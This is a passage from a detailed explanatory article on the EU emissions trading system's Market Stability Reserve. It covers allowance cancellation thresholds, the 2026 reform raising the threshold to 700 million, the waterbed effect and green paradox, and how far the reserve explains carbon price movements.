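| Full release applies below | 300 | 276 | 225 | 184 |
| Maximum release | 100 | 92 | 75 | 61 |

The aim is to keep the reserve in proportion to a shrinking market, but the cap would shrink faster than the level at which intake begins. According to Graichen and colleagues, the cap was about 125% above that level in 2019, but would be only 10% above it by 2030 and about 40% below it by 2040. The surplus that the reserve leaves in the market would therefore grow from about five months' worth of new allowances in 2019 to about 20 months' worth in 2040. Whether that is too much depends on how many allowances companies will need for hedging by then, which is hard to forecast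 so far ahead.

Graichen and colleagues expect the surplus to stay above 600 million allowances until 2040, so in their projection it never falls low enough to trigger a release. From 2033 it exceeds the level at which intake begins, and by 2040 it reaches about 120% of that year's cap. They assume that legislators adopt the whole package, including a slower decline in the cap and extra allowances to finance industrial investment and carbon removal, and that emissions follow a path consistent with the EU's climate targets. If emissions fell faster, as they did in earlier trading periods, the surplus would be larger and the lower intake rate would start to matter.

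## What happens to allowances held in the reserve?

The EU can return an allowance in the reserve to auction, keep it there, or cancel it. The 2015 law allowed only the first two. Legislators added cancellation in 2018. The EU had cancelled more than 3.4 billion allowances by January 2026, and that year the Commission proposed to stop cancelling them.

### A reserve that only delayed supply

Under the 2015 design, an allowance withheld in 2019 still counted towards the total that companies could eventually emit. The argument that backloading would not change the price therefore applied to the reserve too, as long as companies expected the withheld allowances to return to the market while they still needed them.

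At the normal release rate of 100 million a year, though, 3 billion allowances would take 30 years to return, counting from the first year of scarcity. A company planning to 2030 would treat an allowance that returns in the 2050s almost as if it no longer existed. The difference still matters for the climate, because the allowance permits a tonne of emissions whenever it returns. Legislators could also amend the law at any time to speed up the releases.

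Before the EU had any rule for cancelling allowances, the climate think tank Sandbag projected that the reserve would grow to several billion allowances under many scenarios. It warned that such a large stock would endanger market stability and long-term climate goals, and called for a limit on the reserve, with any allowances above it retired. As projected, the reserve grew to over 3 billion allowances by the end of 2022, according to *Shooting blanks*, a briefing from the environmental campaign group Carbon Market Watch.

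Without cancellation, the reserve would have held about 3.8 billion allowances at the start of 2026. Graichen and colleagues estimate the total cap for 2031 to 2040 at around 3.5 billion under current law, so the reserve would have held more than a decade's worth of new allowances.

### Two versions of the cancellation rule

The 2018 reform introduced invalidation, which since 2023 has permanently cancelled allowances that the reserve holds above a set level, the invalidation threshold. No company loses anything it owns, because governments never sold these allowances. Governments gave up the auction revenue when they withheld the allowances, and cancellation means they can't earn it later.

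The first threshold was the number of allowances auctioned in the previous year. This made the amount cancelled unusually sensitive to the reserve's own intake, because each allowance withheld both enlarged the reserve and lowered the threshold. In this invented example, governments plan to auction 700 million allowances and the reserve starts the year with 1,000 million:

| Millions | Smaller intake | Larger intake |
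|---|---|---|
| Withheld during the year | 200 | 250 |
| Auctioned during the year (the threshold) | 500 | 450 |
| In the reserve at year end | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Cancelled | 700 | 800 |

Withholding 50 million more allowances initially increases the cancellation by 100 million, but half of that difference is timing. If governments withhold 200 million the next year in both cases, the threshold is 500 million in both. They then cancel 150 million if they had withheld the extra 50 million the year before, and 200 million if they had not, which reduces the total difference to 50 million.

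The 2023 reform replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one of 400 million allowances from 2024. The European Commission says the aim was to make the reserve's size predictable. One drawback is that the threshold stays the same while the cap and the auctions shrink.

### How much the EU has cancelled

The EU has cancelled allowances four times, each time on 1 January.

| Date | Allowances cancelled (million) |
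|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | about 2,500 |
| 1 January 2024 | about 400 |
| 1 January 2025 | 270.5 |
| 1 January 2026 | 269.7 |
| Total | over 3,400 |

The first figure comes from Carbon Market Watch and the third from the European Commission. The last follows from the Commission's records for 2025. The reserve held exactly 400 million allowances at the start of that year and again on 1 January 2026. In between, it took in 177,877,841 allowances by the end of August and another 91,843,970 by the end of December, so the EU must have cancelled all 269,721,811.

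The 2024 figure is the 3.2 billion total that the European Commission published in April 2026, minus the 2023 and 2025 amounts. Because that total is rounded, the true 2024 figure could differ by tens of millions.

Carbon Market Watch gives a total of over 3.4 billion, and so does CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve (MSR)* (2026), a brief from a Dutch research consultancy. The Commission's total is lower because it leaves out the cancellation of January 2026. It describes the 3.2 billion as cancelled "by the end of 2024", but it must have included the batch of 1 January 2025. By the end of 2024 the reserve had taken in 2.7 billion allowances through its normal operation, plus the 900 million from backloading. Subtracting the cancellations gives

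2.7 + 0.9 − 3.2 = 0.4 billion,

which is what remained after the January 2025 cancellation.

The 2023 cancellation was large because it cleared a stock that had built up over four years, including the backloaded allowances. Since 2024 the reserve has started each year full, so the EU has cancelled each year's entire intake the following January. The EU now cancels withheld allowances within twelve months, unless the surplus shrinks enough for the reserve to start releasing allowances.

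### The balance on 1 January 2027

The intake for 2026 is already fixed, because it depends on the counts for 2024 and 2025. Eight months fall under the older count and four under the newer one:

8/12 × 275.5 + 4/12 × 190.5 = 247.2 million.

Adding this to the opening balance of 400 million gives 647.2 million allowances at the end of 2026. A threshold of 400 million would cancel 247.2 million of them. In October 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to raise the threshold to 700 million, which would cancel none and let the reserve hold another 52.8 million before any cancellation.

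The new threshold has to be in force in time to save the 247 million allowances. The Italian news agency Adnkronos reported in *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* that the Council had yet to formally adopt the deal when the Parliament approved it in late November. The change takes effect three days after publication in the EU's official journal, so publication in January would be too late.

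From January to August 2027 the reserve will take in another 127 million allowances, which would bring the total to 774 million if the EU had cancelled nothing. The intake for the last four months of 2027 depends on the next count. The table compares the agreed threshold with the current one and with what each institution originally wanted.

| Rule | Cancelled on 1 January 2027 (million) | Cancelled on 1 January 2028 (million) |
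|---|---|---|
| Current threshold of 400 million | 247 | at least 127 |
| Parliament: 650 million from February 2027 | 247 | 0 |
| Agreed threshold of 700 million | 0 | at least 74 |
| Council: no cancellation before 2031, then 800 million | 0 | 0 |
| Commission: no further cancellation | 0 | 0 |

Under the Parliament's version, the reserve would have dropped to 400 million allowances in January 2027 and stayed below 650 million for the rest of the year, unless the surplus rose by half. The Brussels Times reported the Parliament's version in *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul* and the Council's in *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026).

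UA.News' *EU to raise ETS allowance withdrawal threshold to 700 million* relays a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, in which a Polish diplomat called the 700 million threshold mainly theoretical and said the real achievement was stopping the cancellations. That is right for January 2027, but the threshold would start to have an effect a year later. RMF24 also said the current rule cancels 16 million allowances a month. That figure appears to be the reserve's monthly intake (190.5 million divided by twelve), which would continue under any of the five rules.

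Raising the threshold by 300 million saves at most 300 million allowances from cancellation, unless the reserve later empties and refills. Once the reserve reaches the new level, the EU again cancels everything that comes in. The Commission's proposal had no such limit on the saving. CE Delft's *Potential impacts of lowering the ETS LRF* (2026), a brief on slowing the cap's decline, assumes that the reserve's intake will gradually fall to zero by 2030. If intake falls in a straight line from 247 million in 2026, the reserve would reach about 1,020 million by 2030 with no cancellation. The EU would cancel 620 million of these allowances under the 400 million threshold and 320 million under the 700 million threshold.

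The threshold may not stay at 700 million. *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (Kefeli, 2026) reports that the two institutions agreed to consider lowering it gradually in the wider reform. If it fell by 4% a year from 2029, like the other limits in the Commission's July package, it would be about 430 million in 2040, close to its level before the increase.

### The Commission's case for a buffer

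The Commission argues that cancellation has served its purpose and that the market will need the allowances later. In support of the first claim, it points out that 3.6 billion allowances had entered the reserve by the end of 2024, nearly four times the excess of 917 million it calculated for 2012.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2024, the surplus fell by only 0.6 billion, from 1.75 billion to 1.15 billion, although 3.6 billion allowances went into the reserve. If governments had auctioned those allowances and emissions had been the same, the surplus would have grown by 3 billion. Most of what the reserve absorbed was therefore surplus that arose after 2012. About half a billion of it came from international credits, which companies can no longer use, and the remaining 2.5 billion or so came from other causes.

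Second, the Commission expects the market to become tight from the mid-2030s. The cap will be small by then and, according to Graichen and colleagues, would come close to zero around 2039 under current law. If a cold winter or a slow roll-out of clean technology kept emissions high, a reserve with more allowances could release them for longer. The Commission wants to increase the reserve's "firepower" for this purpose. It presents the change as urgent because the reserve loses allowances every January, and no later reform of the reserve could bring them back.

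The size of the stock limits releases less than this suggests. At 100 million a year, 400 million allowances last four years and 700 million last seven. CE Delft assumes that net releases will start in 2035, so a reserve of 400 million would run out at the end of 2038. But the Commission's July package would also shrink the maximum release each year, and the six maximum releases from 2035 to 2040 add up to only 408 million. The existing 400 million would then last almost until the end of 2040, unless scarcity arrived earlier or high prices triggered further releases. A bigger reserve would help mainly in the 2040s, so anyone worried about a shortage in the 2030s should want faster releases too.

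Faster releases also carry a risk in a small market. Carbon Market Watch calculates that 100 million allowances would be a quarter of the 2035 cap under current law, and it supports reducing the release as the cap falls.

The effect on prices is also disputed, to some extent within the Commission. In its *Questions and Answers on the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*, the European Commission declines to predict prices and expects no immediate impact on the balance of the market. This is correct for the number of allowances that companies can buy today, because the affected allowances stay in the reserve either way. In its April proposal, however, the Commission warns that continued cancellation would lead to higher prices "both today and in the future". By the same reasoning, ending cancellation should lower prices today, because companies that look ahead would expect more allowances later.

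The Commission published no separate impact assessment for the April proposal and relied on the work it was doing for the July package. It also cited a public consultation in which more respondents considered raising the limit above 400 million important than any other change to the reserve. That result supports the compromise better than it supports abolishing the limit.

### The case for cancellation

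Carbon Market Watch expects the market to remain oversupplied until at least 2031 and probably until 2035, so it wants to keep the cancellation rule unchanged until the second half of the 2030s. It argues that emissions have tended to fall faster than models suggested, and that coal closures, electrification or a recession could create another surplus. It accepts that the market may become short of allowances after 2035, but thinks the existing 400 million allowances in the reserve would be enough.

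The group warns that ending cancellation could add up to 900 million tonnes of emissions. That figure is for the Commission's original proposal, and the briefing does not explain how it was calculated. Emissions could rise that much only if the EU eventually released all the allowances it had saved and companies used them. The compromise saves at most 300 million allowances unless the reserve empties and refills, so it could add at most about a third as much.

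Graichen and colleagues, whose assessment for Öko-Institut predates the compromise, look at cancellation as part of the July package and assume that it ends on 1 January 2027. They add up all the allowances that could be available from 2031 to 2040:

| Source | Allowances (million) |
|---|---|
| Cap under current law | 3,500 |
| Slower decline in the cap | 1,600 |
| Sales to finance carbon removal | 250 |
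| Sales to finance industrial investment | 400 |
| Surplus carried over from 2030 | 600 |
| Left over from the reserve | 1,000 |
| Total | about 7,300 |

Emissions in line with the package's 2040 target would total about 5,400 million tonnes over the decade, so supply would exceed them by 35%.

Ending cancellation causes only a small part of this excess. Of the 1,000 million allowances in the last row, 800 million are in the MSR and 200 million are in the New Entrants Reserve, which holds free allowances for new and expanding plants. Cancelling MSR allowances above a threshold of 700 million would remove 100 million and reduce the decade's excess from about 1,900 million to 1,800 million. Even the current threshold would leave an excess of 1,500 million.

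The higher cap matters much more, and it also changes the argument for a buffer. Under current law, the cap and the surplus carried over from 2030 total 4,100 million allowances, 1,300 million fewer than the emissions in this scenario. Companies would have to cut emissions further than the scenario assumes, and a large reserve could ease the shortage. The July package adds 2,250 million allowances from other sources, which would cover all the emissions and leave 950 million spare before the reserve releases any. This comparison is rough because the surplus figure already assumes the package. But it suggests that the Commission proposed both a large reserve and extra allowances for the same shortage, and that the extra allowances would make the large reserve largely unnecessary if emissions follow the target.

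Sandbag (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the July package with a different method. It counts every unused allowance, including those that companies cannot currently buy. On this broader measure the surplus was 1,902 million at the start of 2026, after that month's cancellation:

| Where the allowances are | Millions |
|---|---|
| In circulation | 874 |
| New Entrants Reserve | 486 |
| MSR | 400 |
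| Unallocated in earlier years | 117 |
| Fund for Greece | 25 |

This was 1.7 times the emissions of 2025. According to Sandbag, the package would add 1,903 million allowances by 2040, and the ratio would reach 5.6 if EU emissions fell to 85% below their 1990 level, or 1.7 again if they fell to only 75% below it.

The ratio more than triples to 5.6, mostly because emissions fall. If emissions in 2040 were around 300 million tonnes, close to the proposed cap, a ratio of 5.6 would mean a surplus of 1.7 billion allowances, slightly less than today's. The ratio shows how many years companies could keep emitting without new allowances, but it depends too heavily on the path of emissions to determine whether the market will be short or oversupplied. Sandbag's figures also assume the Commission's proposals rather than the 700 million threshold.

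Another problem with counting the reserve as future supply is that, in the projection by Graichen and colleagues, it releases nothing under its own rule before 2040. They acknowledge that the 7,300 million figure is theoretical and that not all of the reserve would return to the market. Keeping the allowances does no harm if the surplus persists and the rule stays the same, and the Commission intends to release them if scarcity arrives.

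The stronger reason to cancel is that the rule may change. A reserve of several hundred million allowances is valuable, and legislators can find other uses for it before the surplus falls below 400 million. The 200 million allowances now in the New Entrants Reserve came from the MSR. The July package would leave them in the New Entrants Reserve instead of returning them, and Sandbag expects them to reach the market eventually, possibly through the proposed fund for industrial investment.

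Even after allowances are cancelled, legislators can issue new ones by raising the cap, as the July package would. But they would need to pass a new law that openly increases the total. Spending allowances from a reserve is easier to present as a technical adjustment, although each allowance permits the same amount of emissions.

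## Does the reserve turn lower emissions into a lower cap?

The reserve turns lower emissions into a lower cap while the surplus is large and the reserve is full. If a company leaves an allowance unused, governments auction fewer allowances, and the EU later cancels the allowances they withheld. Economists call this an endogenous cap, because the total that companies can emit in the long run depends on how much they emit in the meantime. But news of future emissions cuts can raise that total.

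### The waterbed effect

Suppose a government closes a coal plant that emits 1 million tonnes a year. Under a fixed cap, the plant's owner needs 1 million fewer allowances a year, which lowers the price a little. A cement works abroad may then find it cheaper to buy allowances than to switch to waste wood, and so emit more. Or an investor may buy the spare allowances and sell them to a steelmaker ten years later. Total emissions end up the same once companies have used all the allowances, because the number of allowances hasn't changed. This is called the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

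Perino, Ritz and Van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, measure the effect as the share of a saving that other emissions offset:

W = 1 − (fall in total emissions ÷ initial saving).

The initial saving is the amount by which emissions would fall if the carbon price stayed the same. W is 1 under a fixed cap, so closing the coal plant does not reduce total emissions. With a carbon tax, the closure frees no allowances and doesn't change the tax rate, so W is 0.

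Legislators can change a fixed cap. If low emissions persuade them to lower it, the closure will have helped reduce total emissions. Perino and colleagues leave this political effect out of their model. It matters in the EU, where a persistent surplus led legislators to create the reserve.

### What one saved tonne does

Cancellation weakens the waterbed effect because it permanently removes some of the allowances that emissions cuts free up. Perino (2018) pointed this out in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, when the EU adopted the cancellation rule.

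If a factory emits one tonne less than expected in a year when the TNAC is above 1,096 million, companies hold one more unused allowance at the end of that year. Governments withhold 24% of the TNAC, so they auction 0.24 fewer allowances, and the surplus is then only 0.76 higher than it would have been without the saving. The next count includes this 0.76, and governments withhold 24% of it, or 0.18. After n years they have withheld

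1 − 0.76ⁿ

of an allowance. The table also shows the result at 12%, the rate that the Commission has proposed from 2028.

| Years of intake | Withheld at 24% | Withheld at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 5 | 75% | 47% |
| 10 | 94% | 72% |

If the reserve is already at its invalidation threshold, the EU cancels all of these additional allowances. After three years of intake at 24%, saving the tonne has therefore lowered total emissions by 0.56 tonnes, and other emitters can still emit the remaining 0.44.

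When the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million allowances, the response is stronger because the reserve's intake rises one for one with the surplus. The surplus at the end of 2025 was in this band, so each tonne saved in 2025 removes one allowance from the auctions between September 2026 and August 2027.

When the surplus is below 833 million allowances, a saved tonne has no effect on auctions unless the surplus later rises above that level again. The surplus at the end of 2026 could be above or below it. If planned supply matches emissions, the surplus will fall to about 776 million, and a tonne saved in 2026 will not affect auctions. If planned supply exceeds emissions by 145 million, as in 2025, the surplus will be about 921 million, and governments will withhold one allowance from auction for each tonne saved.

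These calculations treat each intake as immediate, but the rule's delay can make the response larger than one tonne. By the end of 2026, governments will have withheld only a third of the additional allowance from 2025, so the next count will still include the other two thirds. If that count is also in the band, they will withhold another 0.67 of an allowance, making 1.67 allowances in total. Later counts in the band would gradually correct the excess, but the correction would stop if the surplus fell below 833 million.

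The effect of a saved tonne therefore depends on how long the reserve keeps taking in allowances. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, report that Perino put the effect of a tonne saved in 2018 at 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes. The formula gives almost the same range, from 0.42 for two years of intake at 24% to 0.80 for five years at 24% followed by two at 12%. The effect would be larger if the intake lasted longer, and Silbye and Sørensen (2018), in *Towards a more efficient European carbon market*, thought the surplus might last until the 2050s.

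Perino's title includes the word "temporarily" because the effect disappears when intake stops. Perino and colleagues assumed that intake would stop in 2030 and that the intake rate would fall to 12% in the early 2020s, as the law then provided. On those assumptions, W is 0.21 for a tonne saved in 2020, 0.53 for one saved in 2025 and 1 for one saved in 2030.

### Why announcing a saving can raise emissions

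So far the calculation has ignored the carbon price. A saving lowers the price, which leads other companies to emit more. This only weakens the benefit of a saving that has already happened, but it can reverse the benefit of one that a government announces years ahead.

Gerlagh and colleagues call this reversal a green paradox. The term comes from an older argument that fossil fuel producers who expect strict climate policies will extract more now, which brings emissions forward without increasing their total. In the carbon market the total itself goes up. The argument runs as follows:

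1. Companies can bank allowances, and they or investors look far enough ahead that the price rises at the rate of interest, as in the backloading example.
2. A government announces a policy that will reduce the demand for allowances in a later year, and companies believe it.
3. The price they expect in that year falls, and today's price falls with it.
4. At the lower price, companies emit more today and bank fewer allowances.
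5. The surplus is above 833 million, so a smaller bank means a smaller intake.
6. The EU can cancel only allowances that are in the reserve, so a smaller intake means fewer cancellations.
7. When the saving finally happens, the reserve has stopped taking in allowances, so the saving causes no cancellations to make up for the ones that the announcement prevented.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with two periods. Suppose the EU eventually cancels 80% of any addition to the bank, interest is zero, and a given fall in price raises emissions equally in both periods. A government announces that it will save one tonne in the second period. The lower price adds x tonnes to emissions in each period, so total emissions change by 2x − 1. Companies also bank x fewer allowances, so the EU cancels 0.8x fewer. Companies eventually use every allowance that the EU doesn't cancel, so the two amounts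 must be equal:

2x − 1 = 0.8x, which gives x = 0.83.

Emissions rise by 0.83 tonnes in the first period and fall by 0.17 in the second, so the announcement adds 0.67 tonnes overall. The table compares this with a saving made immediately, and with a fixed cap.

| One tonne saved | Emissions now | Emissions later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, fixed cap | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Later, fixed cap | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
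| Now, 80% cancellation | −0.83 | +0.17 | −0.67 |
| Later, 80% cancellation | +0.83 | −0.17 | +0.67 |

In the paper's general version, δ is the share of additional banked allowances that the EU cancels, and η measures how hard it is to cut emissions now compared with later. A tonne saved now lowers total emissions by

δη ÷ (η + 1 − δ),

and a tonne that a government announces now and saves later raises them by

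δ ÷ (η + 1 − δ).

The example uses δ = 0.8 and η = 1. When between 833 and 1,096 million allowances are in circulation and the reserve is full, δ is close to 1. A one-tonne cut made now then counts almost in full, but a one-tonne cut announced for later adds 1/η tonnes to total emissions, which is more than one tonne if cuts are easier now than later.

Gerlagh and colleagues also simulated the EU market year by year from 2019 to 2066, using the rules adopted in 2018. In their baseline, the reserve takes in allowances until 2048. A tonne saved without warning in 2020 lowers total emissions by 0.97 tonnes. If a government announces in 2020 that it will save a tonne in 2048 or later, total emissions rise by 0.86 tonnes. Announcing the same saving in 2025 or 2030 raises emissions by less, because the announcement can't affect earlier banking. An unexpected saving after 2048 doesn't change the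 total.

### How far the paradox applies

The paradox depends heavily on companies' foresight. Gerlagh and colleagues assume that companies foresee the market perfectly up to 2066, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They chose the model's parameters so that the price in 2019 is €21 with the reserve and €7.50 without it, so they attribute the whole rise to the reserve. If companies plan only five or ten years ahead, a coal closure due in 2048 will hardly affect today's price.

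The surplus is now close to the threshold of 833 million allowances, so the reserve might stop taking in allowances within a few years. A saving due in 2030 could then come too late to cause any cancellations, and an announcement would have fewer years in which to reduce the intake. The figure of 0.86 applies to a market with three decades of intake, so it isn't a good estimate for today's market.

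The paradox also depends on nobody adjusting the supply of allowances when a government announces a policy. Gerlagh and colleagues recommend cutting future supply at the same time. They were worried about the European Green Deal, the EU's 2019 plan to cut emissions sharply by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. The EU later made the cap fall faster, and individual countries can cut supply on a smaller scale. Germany gave up auctioning 514,000 allowances because of plants that closed in 2023, according to the European Commission. But such cuts bring back the case-by-case decisions that the reserve was supposed to replace.

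A different formula for the intake wouldn't remove the problem. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2019), in *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox*, prove that whenever supply responds to quantities in this way, some fall in demand will increase total emissions. They favour tying cancellation to the price, since a fall in demand lowers the price no matter when the fall occurs.

Cancellation itself still greatly reduces total emissions in the baseline simulation, where the EU cancels 6.9 billion allowances. The paradox concerns the effect of adding another policy on top.

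An endogenous cap may also be impossible to predict, even with perfect information. In the simulation, three starting prices (€21.00, €21.30 and €21.40) were all consistent with the same demand for allowances. A higher starting price leads companies to bank slightly more, which can keep the surplus above 833 million for another year and trigger a large additional intake. That intake justifies the higher price. Cancellations differed by almost 200 million allowances between the lowest and highest prices. Gerlagh and colleagues warn that a large company could exploit this jump in intake by buying enough allowances to push the surplus over 833 million and then selling at a profit. The 2023 reform removed the jump, so this risk should now be smaller.

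### What national climate policies achieve

Most national policies cut emissions over many years, so their early and late effects partly offset each other. In the two-period example, a policy that cuts half a tonne now and half a tonne later leaves total emissions unchanged, because the early cut lowers the total by 0.33 tonnes and the late cut raises it by the same amount.

Bringing savings forward can have the opposite result. Perino and colleagues describe a government that amends its coal phase-out to close old, inefficient plants sooner while letting efficient new ones run longer. If the amendment saves 1.5 tonnes now and adds 0.5 tonnes later, the net saving is one tonne, but total emissions in the two-period example fall by 1.33 tonnes, so W is negative.

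National policies also lose some of their effect through internal leakage, which means that emissions move to another country in the same carbon market while the carbon price stays the same. Perino and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula:

fall in total emissions = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × domestic saving,

where L is the share of the saving that leaks. A planned Dutch minimum carbon price for power stations shows how much can disappear. One estimate that they use has the measure cutting Dutch emissions by 26 million tonnes in 2030 but EU emissions by only 4 million, because Dutch utilities would import more electricity. That makes L about 0.85. With a W of 0.21, each tonne saved in the Netherlands in 2020 would have lowered total emissions by only 0.12 tonnes.

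A joint minimum price in the Benelux countries, France and Germany would leak less, at 0.61, and each tonne saved would have lowered total emissions by 0.31 tonnes in 2020 and 0.18 in 2025. Support for renewable energy has negative leakage, because extra wind power also displaces fossil generation in neighbouring countries. One of the paper's illustrations uses an L of −0.25, which would bring the reduction to 0.99 tonnes with the same W of 0.21. The design of a national policy can therefore matter as much as the reserve.

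### Buy, bank, burn

People and organisations outside the market can buy allowances and cancel them, a practice known as burning. Carbonkiller in the Netherlands and The Compensators in Germany offer this to the public. Under a fixed cap, each burned allowance prevents one tonne of emissions.

With the reserve, burning an allowance reduces the surplus, so governments withhold fewer allowances and the EU cancels fewer. *Climate-conscious consumers and the buy, bank, burn program* (Gerlagh and Heijmans, 2019) models this effect over two periods, with 80% cancellation as in the example above. Its formula gives a reduction of 0.33 tonnes for each allowance burned immediately. Tilburg University's public summary, *Manipulation of the carbon emissions system threatens climate targets* (2019), gives 0.4 tonnes.

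The buyer cuts emissions much more by holding the allowance until the reserve stops taking in allowances and then burning it. Companies know they will never get the allowance back, so the price rises and they emit 0.83 tonnes less in the first period. The bank, which includes the buyer's allowance, grows by 0.83 allowances, and the EU cancels 0.67 more. The burned allowance and the extra cancellations together cut total emissions by 1.67 tonnes.

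This is the green paradox in reverse, because expected scarcity increases cancellations just as expected abundance reduces them. Cutting future supply can therefore offset the effect of an announced saving. The saving alone raises total emissions by 0.67 tonnes, but removing one allowance later lowers them by 1.67 tonnes, for a net reduction of exactly one tonne.

Waiting to delete an allowance is also better if companies are short-sighted. If the price doesn't react, buying and holding an allowance leaves the surplus and the intake unchanged, and deleting it later still prevents a full tonne. Deleting it immediately prevents only 0.44 tonnes if three years of intake at 24% follow. With the surplus in the band, immediate deletion may prevent nothing, because each allowance deleted in 2025 reduced the next intake by one. The Compensators announced in November 2017, as the EU was finalising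 the new rules, that they would temporarily stop deleting allowances.

Gerlagh and Heijmans regard the strategy as a flaw in the rules. The buyer pays for one tonne, while the companies in the market bear the cost of the other 0.67. The objection is fair in principle, but the amounts are small so far. By the end of 2025 the European Commission had counted 739,044 voluntary cancellations since 2013, less than 0.1% of the surplus. That figure excludes any allowances people are holding to cancel later.

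### What a higher invalidation threshold changes

These results hold only when the reserve is full, because the EU then cancels any additional allowance that enters it. If the reserve has room, it keeps the allowance and may return it to auction later. The table applies the two-period example to both cases, assuming that the reserve eventually releases everything it keeps.

| Action | Change in total emissions, reserve full (tonnes) | Change in total emissions, reserve with room (tonnes) |
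|---|---|---|
| Save one tonne now | −0.67 | 0 |
| Announce now, save one tonne later | +0.67 | 0 |
| Burn one allowance now | −0.33 | −1 |
| Buy one now, burn it later | −1.67 | −1 |

Ending cancellation, as the Commission proposed in April 2026, would have put the market permanently in the right-hand column. The green paradox would have disappeared, but so would the benefit of saving a tonne early, and the waterbed effect would have returned in full. CE Delft recommended keeping cancellation and raising the threshold so that the reserve could grow in a controlled way. The EU took this approach when it agreed on a threshold of 700 million allowances.

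If the new threshold is in force by 1 January 2027, it will barely change the effect of saving an additional tonne of emissions. The reserve will pass 700 million allowances during 2027, so a tonne saved in 2025 will still lead to a cancellation, in January 2028.

If the threshold takes effect later, the EU will first cut the reserve to 400 million allowances. The reserve will then hold only about 527 million by August 2027, leaving room for another 173 million. Until later intakes fill that room, each tonne of emissions saved will move an allowance into the reserve without cancelling it.

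## Did the reserve raise and steady the carbon price, and would a price trigger do better?

The allowance price rose from about €5 in 2017 to nearly €90 in October 2026. The reserve probably caused part of that rise, because it kept billions of allowances out of the auctions, but researchers disagree about how large a part. There is little evidence that the reserve made the price steadier. A price trigger would respond faster and avoid some of the reserve's errors, but in the markets that use one, it has worked only near the price levels regulators chose.

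### The price from 2013 to 2026

| Date | Price (€) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 3.09 | The Parliament rejects backloading |
| May 2017 | about 5 | Legislators are still negotiating the cancellation rule |
| December 2018 | about 25 | The reserve is about to start |
| March 2020 | about 16 | First pandemic lockdowns |
| December 2021 | about 80 | Gas shortage and a stricter 2030 climate target |
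| March 2022 | below 60 | Russia has invaded Ukraine |
| February 2023 | just over 100 | Record high |
| February 2024 | about 52 | Weak demand and extra auctions |
| January 2026 | 90 | Traders expect smaller auctions |
| March 2026 | 64 | Politicians call for weaker rules |
| October 2026 | 88.86 | Gas is expensive again |

The peak and trough of early 2026 come from ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the yearly report of the EU's financial markets regulator. The report gives average prices of €83 for 2023, €65 for 2024 and €74 for 2025. The October figure is the month-end price from Poland's emissions agency KOBiZE, as reported in nettg.pl's *Ceny uprawnień do emisji CO2 wzrosły w październiku o 5 proc*.

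The price tripled during 2018, from about €8 to €25, before the reserve had withheld any allowances. If the reserve caused that rise, it did so because companies and investors expected smaller auctions from 2019 and cancellations from 2023, and bought allowances in advance.

### Why the reserve can't take all the credit

The 2018 reform doubled the reserve's intake rate, introduced cancellation and made the cap fall faster from 2021. Each change would reduce the supply of allowances, and traders learned of all three from the same negotiations, so it is impossible to tell from the price alone how much each one affected it.

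The later part of the rise has even more possible causes. In 2021 the EU adopted its stricter 2030 target, and the Commission proposed a smaller cap to match. Gas prices also rose sharply that year. When gas is expensive, power companies burn more coal, which emits about twice as much per unit of electricity, so they need more allowances.

Legislators also increased supply by bringing forward auctions to pay for the EU's move away from Russian energy. These auctions should raise €20 billion between 2023 and 2026, according to ESMA. The extra sales are one likely reason the price fell in 2024 even though the reserve was withholding about 270 million allowances a year.

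The link between gas and carbon prices is unstable. *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets* (Maciejowski and Leonelli, 2026) cites a study by Berrisch and colleagues (2023), which found that the correlation had hovered around +0.3 but dropped to −0.4 in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Carbon prices fell as gas became scarce, probably because investors needed cash and expected a recession.

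Lovcha and colleagues (2021) attributed 65–90% of the carbon price's variance over business cycles to commodity prices. Dittmann and colleagues (2025) attributed at most 12% to energy prices in the 2013–2020 trading period and less than 1% after that. Differences in method and time scale may explain much of the gap, but the estimates are too far apart for anyone to subtract the effect of gas prices from the carbon price and credit the reserve with the rest.

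Events in 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In the first half of the year, regulation was the main influence on the market and the carbon price had largely stopped following the gas price, according to the Italian energy publication RiEnergia. In October, KOBiZE named expensive gas as the main support for the carbon price. Late that month, European gas passed €100 per megawatt-hour, according to Euronews' *European gas price crosses €100 for first time since 2022 crisis* (2026).

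Price reactions to news about the reserve are hard to interpret because they reflect how the news differs from what traders expected, rather than the effect of the rule. The Commission's April proposal to stop cancelling allowances would have increased future supply, which should lower the price. Instead, the proposal helped drive the price up, and allowances for December delivery reached €73.67 on 9 April, according to S&P Global. Traders had feared worse. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* notes that some politicians had called for suspending the whole market, so ending cancellation seemed mild by comparison.

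### What the models find

Simulation models avoid this problem by comparing the same market with and without a reserve. Their results depend on assumptions about companies' foresight.

*Procrastinating Reform* (Perino and Willner, 2016) models the original reserve, which only delayed the supply of allowances. If companies have banked enough allowances to cover the delay, the reserve doesn't change the price, and backloading might not have changed it for the same reason. If they haven't, the price rises at first, then falls below where it would have been without the reserve when the withheld allowances return to the market. On this view, the 2015 reserve could raise the price only by lowering it in a later decade, and cancelling allowances made a lasting increase possible.

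I4CE (2022), a French climate economics institute, simulated the years 2015 to 2030 and found that the reserve raised the price by roughly €15 a tonne by 2030, in 2010 euros. In the simulation, the reserve also added €1.7 billion to the cost of cutting emissions over the period, and the power sector bore about two thirds of that. The actual price rose far more than €15, so either the simulation understated the reserve's effect or, more plausibly, much of the rise had other causes.

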